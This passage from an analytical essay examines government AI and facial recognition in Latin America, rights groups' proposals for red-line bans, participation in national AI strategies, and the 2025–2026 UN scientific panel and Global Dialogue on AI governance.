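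Al Sur's 2025 update of its 2021 survey found 83 facial recognition initiatives in 15 countries, according to Clarín's *Reconocimiento facial* (2026), but some of the increase comes from looking at more countries. In Brazil alone, the Federal Public Defender's Office and the research centre CESeC counted at least 376 active projects in April 2025, which could monitor nearly 83 million people, as O Jacaré's *Estudo aponta riscos de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial* (2025) reports. The 2021 survey had found six there. Use has surely grown, but a gap that large suggests the first survey also missed many local systems, and Venturini and Garay had warned that their list was incomplete. In Chile, the transport ministry announced a pilot in 2025 that would let passengers pay with their faces, according to Global Voices' *When surveillance becomes part of the landscape* (2026).

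The survey's clearest case of harm comes from Buenos Aires, where police used cameras to look for fugitives. The system falsely matched at least two people, and police held one of them for six days. Courts later stopped the system, though Clarín reports that similar ones are spreading in the provinces. Venturini and Garay also cite a count from Brazil in which 90% of 151 people arrested through facial recognition were Black. That is strong evidence that Black people bear most of the burden of the technology, but it doesn't show how many of the arrests were mistakes or whether Black people make up a similar share of other arrests.

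### Watching protests

The bus station cameras in the earlier hypothetical would have kept some people away on the day of a protest. Governments have since announced facial recognition specifically for protests. *Uso de sistemas de reconocimiento facial y ciberpatrullaje en contextos de protesta* (Camacho Gutiérrez, 2025) collects examples from three countries for a UN expert on freedom of assembly. Derechos Digitales submitted the evidence in November 2025, and much of it comes from press reports.

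In Argentina, police reportedly used a Russian program called LUNA to identify people who threw stones at Congress during protests in 2022. In March 2025, after clashes at a pensioners' march, the security ministry reportedly sought the arrest of at least 29 people it had identified with LUNA. The authorities have refused requests for technical and purchasing details. President Javier Milei had also said the government would use facial recognition to find protesters who received state benefits, and would cut off their payments. A court temporarily barred such cuts in March 2025, and there is no public count of how many people, if any, had already lost money.

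Peru's police announced before youth protests in Lima in September 2025 that they would use facial recognition to identify people who caused violence. It isn't known whether anyone faced charges as a result.

Colombia's example is weaker evidence of surveillance but more useful for understanding deterrence. In November 2019, police announced that a helicopter with facial recognition would watch the protests. Prosecutors later said they had identified no protesters with it, and the police said it was still being tested. Dejusticia, a Colombian rights group, concluded that the announcement was an attempt to discourage people from protesting. It could have had that effect even if the system never identified anyone.

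None of these examples includes a count of how many people stayed at home. Amnesty International's *Estado de vigilancia* (2026) also treats surveillance's deterrent effect as a central concern in Argentina. The country's security ministry spent at least $1.2 million on surveillance technology in 2024 and 2025, including facial recognition and social media monitoring tools, according to JURIST's *Amnesty International decries Argentina’s expanding AI surveillance as tool of social control*.

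### The governments' case

Governments have real problems to solve. Colombia's courts are congested, students in Guanajuato drop out of school, and Brazil had to pay tens of millions of people during a pandemic. In child protection, Universidad Diego Portales (2026) argues that research clearly shows it is possible to identify the children most at risk of further maltreatment. This supports risk prediction in general, but the claim is about children who have already been harmed, whereas Alerta Niñez screens out cases already in the protection system.

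Officials promise that facial recognition will identify criminals and make cities safer. In *Regulating facial recognition in Latin America*, Caeiro (2022) attributes its spread to fear of crime in large cities, effective salesmanship by surveillance companies and politicians' faith in technical solutions. The chance of greater social control also attracted some governments, especially authoritarian ones.

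The evidence of benefit is strongest for administrative tasks. Brazil's payments arrived quickly and on a huge scale. EmpleaPY registered about 64,000 people and arranged more than 16,000 job contacts in six months, but those figures don't show how many people found work because of it. SATPE is the only system in the table with a finding on its main goal, and it didn't reduce school dropout.

There is less evidence on whether these systems improve safety. Chile's police checked their crime prediction system against their own accuracy targets, which is little evidence of whether the patrols it directed prevented any crime. Al Sur's survey form had fields for contracts, laws, audits and abuses, but none for crimes solved or prevented. The survey therefore can't show that the cameras fail, though it found that governments had rarely arranged the independent checks that could prove they work.

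The evidence of harm has the same limits. Researchers chose these cases because the systems were important or troubling, so we can't infer from them what share of all government systems in the region have problems. Two known false matches in Buenos Aires could have come from a handful of alerts or from thousands, and many victims of errors never learn that software was involved. Machado (2025), in *Techno-authoritarian imaginaries in Latin America*, finds that the region's political and social context strongly influences civil society's opposition to facial recognition. The survey's subtitle calls the technology "perverse", so its researchers probably looked harder for harm than for benefit.

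Case studies are much better at showing what protections are missing. A single surveillance contract signed before the law that allows it proves that officials can buy surveillance without legal authority. Similarly, a benefits system with no appeals process shows how eligible people can lose money and have no recourse except going to court. Governments can fix these problems without knowing how often they happen, but they would need much better data to decide whether a system's benefits outweigh its harms.

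### Red lines

Some rights groups want to remove certain systems from that calculation by banning them. On 3 July 2026, days before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Global Partners Digital (GPD) called for outright bans in an unsigned text, *Drawing the Line* (2026). Canales had suggested two candidates for bans in 2023, social scoring and biometric mass surveillance. GPD's list includes both and adds predictive policing and systems built to manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities.

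GPD starts from the existing rule that a state may limit rights such as privacy only by lawful, necessary and proportionate means. It then separates harms that better design or oversight can reduce from harms inherent in a system's purpose. No safeguard can make a system of the second kind comply with the rule, so GPD argues that governments should ban it. On this reasoning, such a ban, or "red line", creates no new obligation, because it covers only systems that could never comply with the existing rule.

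The argument works well for permanent face scanning of whole crowds. Such a system must process the faces of thousands of people whom nobody suspects, however accurate it is. Social scoring, which rates people on their general behaviour and rewards or punishes them for it, has a similar flaw because it can penalise someone in one part of life for unrelated conduct in another.

Predictive policing is harder to rule out in every form. Chile's system predicts where crime will happen, while other tools predict who will commit it. Biased records can distort both, but using a map to send an extra patrol to a street intrudes less on any one person than keeping a list of people predicted to offend. GPD doesn't say whether its ban would cover both, or argue that every version must fail the legal test. It relies instead on "broad agreement" among governments, technologists, civil society and faith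 leaders, which can help a ban pass but doesn't prove that existing law already requires one.

GPD also says human rights law binds "both states and companies". But treaties generally don't bind companies directly, so a ban on private systems would usually need new legislation.

Enforcement would fall mainly to governments. GPD asks them to define the red lines, commit to them and pay for monitoring. It also wants the leaders of the UN dialogue to include the red lines in the dialogue's official outcomes, and technology companies to build the limits into their products. GPD names no court, regulator or penalty, though it promised a later policy brief on enforcement. Enforcement could be difficult in Latin America, because the police forces and ministries that buy these systems belong to the governments that would have to enforce the bans.

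GPD's proposal says little about the dangerous capabilities of advanced models. It defines red lines as bans on "AI systems and uses", but all its examples concern what people build or use a system to do. A general-purpose model that could help someone make a biological weapon or evade its developer's control would cross none of the red lines it lists. GPD mentions capabilities only when it asks the UN's scientific panel on AI to gather evidence on high-risk ones for future discussions.

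## Who should take part in making the rules, and has the Global South been heard?

Latin American governments began writing national AI strategies around the time they were buying systems like Alerta Niñez. In her 2020 chapter, Canales compared how five of them developed their strategies, and thought that only Uruguay had opened the process properly.

### National AI strategies

Uruguay's consultation ran from April to June 2019 and had four stages. The government asked for views on principles for the state's use of AI, analysed the replies, consulted people again on the strategy itself, and then approved the final text. Companies of different sizes, academics, technical experts and civil society took part. The second round let them see how officials had interpreted their first answers and raise objections.

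Mexico ran a survey from 15 August to 15 September 2018 and presented it as a way to democratise the debate on AI. It drew 1,585 responses. Government, business and academia accounted for 92% of them, and the social sector for 3%, or about 48 people. Half of the respondents were in the State of Mexico, where roughly one in seven Mexicans lives, and 62% were men.

The other three countries fell short in different ways. Chile's science minister appointed ten experts, most of them distinguished academics, with no clear plan for hearing anyone else. Argentina held working groups and conferences attended mostly by companies and universities. Colombia consulted people on a digital transformation policy that became an AI strategy late in the process, so most of the comments it received were not about AI.

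Canales gives a breakdown of respondents for Mexico but not for Uruguay, so she shows that Uruguay designed a better process but not that a wider public used it. She also argues that broad participation improves policy by bringing in evidence and expertise that officials lack, citing a study of cybersecurity policymaking that Derechos Digitales and GPD published in 2017. The claim is plausible, but she doesn't test it by comparing the strategies the five processes produced.

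Two years later, *Artificial Intelligence and Participation in Latin America* (Hernández, Canales and de Souza, 2022) examined participation in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Uruguay, which had all finished their strategies. Canales's name is on the cover, but the credits attribute the text to Laura Hernández and Michel de Souza alone. The researchers drew up six criteria, including whether the consultation reached diverse groups and whether anyone could trace what happened to a comment. In each country, people who had taken part filled in a form, and the researchers added official documents.

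All four governments had made some effort, usually by taking comments through a website or by email. Hernández and colleagues judged that this was not enough to give citizens power over policies that could affect their rights. Historically marginalised groups and people with disabilities were largely missing, and participants often couldn't find out whether officials had accepted their comments, or why not. The researchers recommend involving people from the design stage, using offline channels for those without good internet access, and publishing what happens to each comment. More recently, *De la Red a los algoritmos*, a summary published by LACNIC, the region's internet address registry, lists much the same faults in Latin American AI policymaking, including the dominance of governments and companies.

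### Being consulted and having influence

Hernández and colleagues borrow a scale with seven levels of participation. At the third level, consultation, people can comment, but others make the decision and don't promise to use the comments. At the fifth level, participants help make the decision, and at the seventh they control it. Mexico's survey would reach the third level at most, no matter how many people answered it.

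In her chapter, Canales argues that automated decisions in Latin America can reinforce forms of social control that have long protected the privileged at the expense of the most vulnerable. She also wanted more Latin Americans to take part in the B-Tech Project, in which the UN human rights office applies the UN Guiding Principles to technology companies. They could explain how the industry's dealings with governments affected people in the region.

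Global Partners Digital's unsigned guide *UN AI Governance* argues more broadly that people in the Global South are among the most exposed to harm from AI and have had the least influence over the rules. A UN count supports the claim about influence. In 2024, 118 countries belonged to none of the major international AI governance initiatives, while seven, all developed, belonged to every one, according to UN DESA's *UN Opens Historic Debate on Global AI Governance*. The count probably understates the imbalance, since a country can join an initiative and still have little effect on it.

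### Proposals for the UN bodies

The Global Digital Compact was supposed to broaden participation in AI governance. In it, UN member states agreed in September 2024 to create a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance, but left the details for later negotiations. GPD and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a Dutch non-governmental organisation, submitted joint proposals in February 2025. The proposals drew on the study of international AI bodies that Canales had co-written in 2024, but they represent the position of the two organisations.

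ECNL and Global Partners Digital's *Consultation on the AI Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue* proposed a panel of 50 to 100 people, chosen through a public call overseen by an independent committee with members from each stakeholder group. The panel would include experts in human rights and labour as well as computer science, along with people from communities that AI affects. It would also write guidance on human rights impact assessments. The two organisations wanted the panel to state openly where experts disagree rather than force a consensus.

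They wanted the dialogue to avoid the General Assembly's rules of procedure, which restrict outsiders' role. They took the Internet Governance Forum as their model because its structure is open and participants can shape the agenda. Canales had sat on the forum's advisory group. They also wanted the dialogue to use existing ways of holding governments to account, such as the Universal Periodic Review, in which states examine each other's human rights records.

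The negotiations at first moved towards these ideas. According to *Final Stretch, High Stakes*, an unsigned article published by Global Partners Digital (GPD) on 17 June 2025, the first revised draft included an independent appointment committee and a fully multistakeholder dialogue. The second revision dropped the committee and, in GPD's reading, limited stakeholders to a single plenary segment of the dialogue. It also confined both bodies to non-military AI. GPD objected that many systems have both military and civilian uses, so the limit could exclude technology that affects human rights. The article, published a week before the last scheduled round of informal talks, ended with three demands.

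### What governments adopted

The General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325 by consensus on 26 August 2025. Comparing the draft GPD criticised, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), with the final text, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), shows how little GPD gained on its three demands:

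| GPD's demand | Second revised draft | Adopted resolution |
|---|---|---|
| A broader role for stakeholders in choosing the panel | Open call; the Secretary-General proposes 40 names, considering nominations from states "and other nominations" | Same procedure, but it mentions only states' nominations |
| A dialogue that involves all stakeholders and avoids purely state-negotiated outcomes | Multistakeholder plenary, thematic discussions and a summary by the co-chairs | Same format, plus later consultations among governments |
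| Stronger links to UN human rights bodies | None named | None named |

On the first demand, GPD ended up slightly worse off. The call for candidates is still open, but the General Assembly appoints the members and no stakeholder committee has a say. GPD and ECNL did get another change they had asked for in February, as the resolution requires candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, which the draft had only encouraged. It also allows no more than two members from any one country or organisation.

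The second demand had a mixed result. The resolution describes a dialogue "involving Governments and all relevant stakeholders", and the co-chairs write the summary themselves, so governments don't negotiate it line by line. But the co-chairs of the second dialogue must also hold consultations among governments to agree on priorities for international AI governance. Other stakeholders can contribute views, which the co-chairs will take into account. The draft that GPD criticised did not include these consultations. The third revision went further than the final text and planned consultations on a separate AI governance resolution, according to CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*.

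GPD clearly did not get the third. Human rights are one of the dialogue's seven themes, but the resolution doesn't mention the UN human rights office, the Universal Periodic Review or the independent experts who investigate abuses for the Human Rights Council. Those bodies can still take part, but they have no assigned role, so a government that dislikes their findings can leave them out of the discussion.

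### The first Global Dialogue

In the spring of 2026, civil society groups tried to secure through the dialogue's working methods what they had not secured in the resolution. In *Intervention at the Stakeholder Consultation for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, delivered on 18 March, Derechos Digitales' public policy director, Lara Castro (2026), asked the organisers to keep the process grounded in human rights law and open to all stakeholders. In May, the Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026), whose 25 members include GPD and Derechos Digitales, asked for non-governmental participants to get at least half of the speaking time and for the co-chairs to report which contributions they had and had not used. It also requested travel funding, low-bandwidth ways to join online, and host countries that participants could enter without visa trouble.

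The coalition asked for the dialogue to look beyond "AI safety" to harms that people in the Global South already experience, such as exploitative data-labelling work, and contrasted these with "hypothetical future risks". That contrast is too sharp, because a country without technical staff is badly placed to deal with either current harms or future risks. Tech Policy Press' *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, which also argues from a Global South perspective, points out that a regulator who can't evaluate a frontier model creates a problem for everyone.

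The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, co-chaired by the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 stakeholder organisations. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars, puts the total above 4,200.

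GPD had asked the co-chairs to put red lines in the official outcomes. The co-chairs instead reported four areas of emerging agreement, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists: AI's promise for development, the divides in computing power and skills, respect for human rights, and the need for cooperation. Under the human rights point, which emphasizes protecting children, rights "must be considered" throughout a system's life. This is much weaker than a ban, because a ministry could consider the rights of everyone in a crowd and still scan their faces.

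Outside assessments were mixed. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) saw a rare opportunity at a time when other routes for international cooperation are closing. In *Advancing AI Governance through Practical, Contextualized Policy Ideas*, Hickok, Kakkar and Pielemeier (2026), who run a project on participation in AI governance, treated the meeting as a first step and thought it critical that human rights were among its four main subjects. GPD rates the process "partly open", meaning civil society faces medium barriers to taking part. It also notes that the summary has less political weight because governments didn't negotiate it. This is awkward for GPD, which had argued against purely state-negotiated outcomes. Governments are more likely to stand by a text they negotiated, although outsiders find it harder to influence.

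On the seven-level scale, the Geneva dialogue was a consultation. Stakeholders could speak, with no assurance that anyone would act on what they said. Governments were in a similar position for those two days, but unlike most civil society groups, they will move up the scale when they negotiate priorities after the second dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

### "Finding a North Star"

GPD published Canales's post *Finding a North Star for UN AI Governance* on 2 October 2026, three months after Geneva. Canales writes that AI has already shaken humanity, but that its effect on human rights should be a matter of choice, not chance. With the UN bodies in place, she asks "who is called to make those choices?" In 2020, her first question had been what AI was for.

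Others had already noticed that the dialogue lacked a north star, a fixed point to steer by. In July, Komaitis (2026) argued in *The Internet Had a North Star* that the internet once had such a guide and that the Geneva dialogue had shown AI does not. Canales's earlier work suggests she would choose international human rights law. That would settle what governments should aim for, but it only partly answers her question about who chooses. The UN covenant on civil and political rights gives citizens a right to take part in public affairs, which is a good reason to consult them at home, but it doesn't entitle a group from Asunción to a seat at a negotiation in New York.

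Pressure to base AI governance on human rights grew that same week. MAP-AI, the project Hickok and colleagues work on, published an open letter with 80 endorsements from organisations and individuals on the same day as Canales's post. Four days later the Human Rights Council adopted Resolution 63/15 on AI without a vote. In the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?*, Shany describes it as the Council's first resolution on AI and human rights. The resolution doesn't create the formal links GPD wanted in 2025, but campaigners can cite it as an agreed UN text in the 2027 talks.

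### Two Southern positions

Many Global South governments and GPD want different things. The Group of 77, a UN negotiating bloc of more than 130 developing countries, usually speaks together with China. According to GPD, the two could not support the draft resolution in June 2025. They wanted the new bodies to put member states first and to help developing countries write their own AI policies and laws, with little room for other stakeholders. GPD opposes this position, but its summary is consistent with the bloc's statement in Geneva, in which EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom.

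There are good arguments for the bloc's priorities. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capabilities as concentrated mainly in the United States and China. A government without its own experts cannot bargain with the companies that sell these systems, and may let foreign consultants draft its laws. The General Assembly is also one of the few places where Paraguay's vote counts as much as the United States'. An open forum weakens that advantage because it also admits the companies, which can send more people than a small country has in its whole mission. A poor country might reasonably prefer a forum limited to governments.

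The argument for GPD's position comes from cases like Argentina's reported use of facial recognition against protesters and the lack of an administrative appeal for Brazil's emergency payments. In a negotiation between governments, the state that caused the harm represents the people it harmed. More computing power and better-trained officials would not change that, and could make surveillance more effective.

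The bloc is right about resources, and GPD is right that governments can't be trusted to report their own abuses. The real conflict is over who controls the agenda. These two positions conflict less than the negotiations suggest, since GPD's coalition also asked for funding and training for Southern countries, and building a data centre in Accra doesn't require excluding civil society from the negotiations.

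The bloc also doesn't speak for every Southern government. Uruguay is a member, but in Geneva it called for AI grounded in international human rights law, as did the EU and Australia. Japan, a rich democracy outside the bloc, didn't mention human rights. The legal scholars at EJIL: Talk! think access to technology is the most likely basis for actual commitments, because nearly everyone wants it. Governments could therefore end up funding access but only discussing human rights.

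The next contest is over the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, when the General Assembly may also decide whether the panel and the dialogue continue. Schoemaker (2026), in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, warns that a little-noticed decision on the review's scope could settle much of the outcome in advance. He argues that technical standards reflect the assumptions of the people who write them, and that everyone else pays to adapt.

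### Who can afford to attend

Anyone may attend an open forum, but well-funded groups attend more often, and most of those are in the North. A digital rights group in Ghana needs flights, hotel rooms and Swiss visas to attend two days of meetings in Geneva, while GPD's staff are a short flight away. ECNL and GPD partly admitted this problem in their February 2025 proposals, where they wrote that under-represented groups are less able to keep taking part when participation is voluntary, and asked for money to support them. The resolution only encourages governments, companies and foundations to offer travel support and to make their contributions public.

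GPD is itself an example of the problem. It is a British organisation that has received money from several Western governments, and it hosts the Freedom Online Coalition's support unit. Canales joined the UK delegation, in a supporting role, for the 2026 plenipotentiary conference of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications. She also co-wrote a guide to the conference for civil society groups, so she used her access partly to help others gain it. Still, she was a Chilean expert on a British delegation, and a sceptical diplomat from the Group of 77 could fairly ask whether she adds to the Global South's voice or to Britain's.

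GPD can answer that it works with organisations in more than 30 Southern countries, and that its coalition includes groups from Brazil, Chile and West Africa. That is a reasonable defence if those groups help set the coalition's demands, but the shared texts don't show who drafted what, so outsiders can't tell whether they do.

In February 2025, GPD and ECNL proposed that the UN remove from the "civil society" category any organisation whose corporate funding influences its strategic objectives. That rule would give GPD good reason to publish how much it gets from Google and Meta, which would make the question easier to settle.
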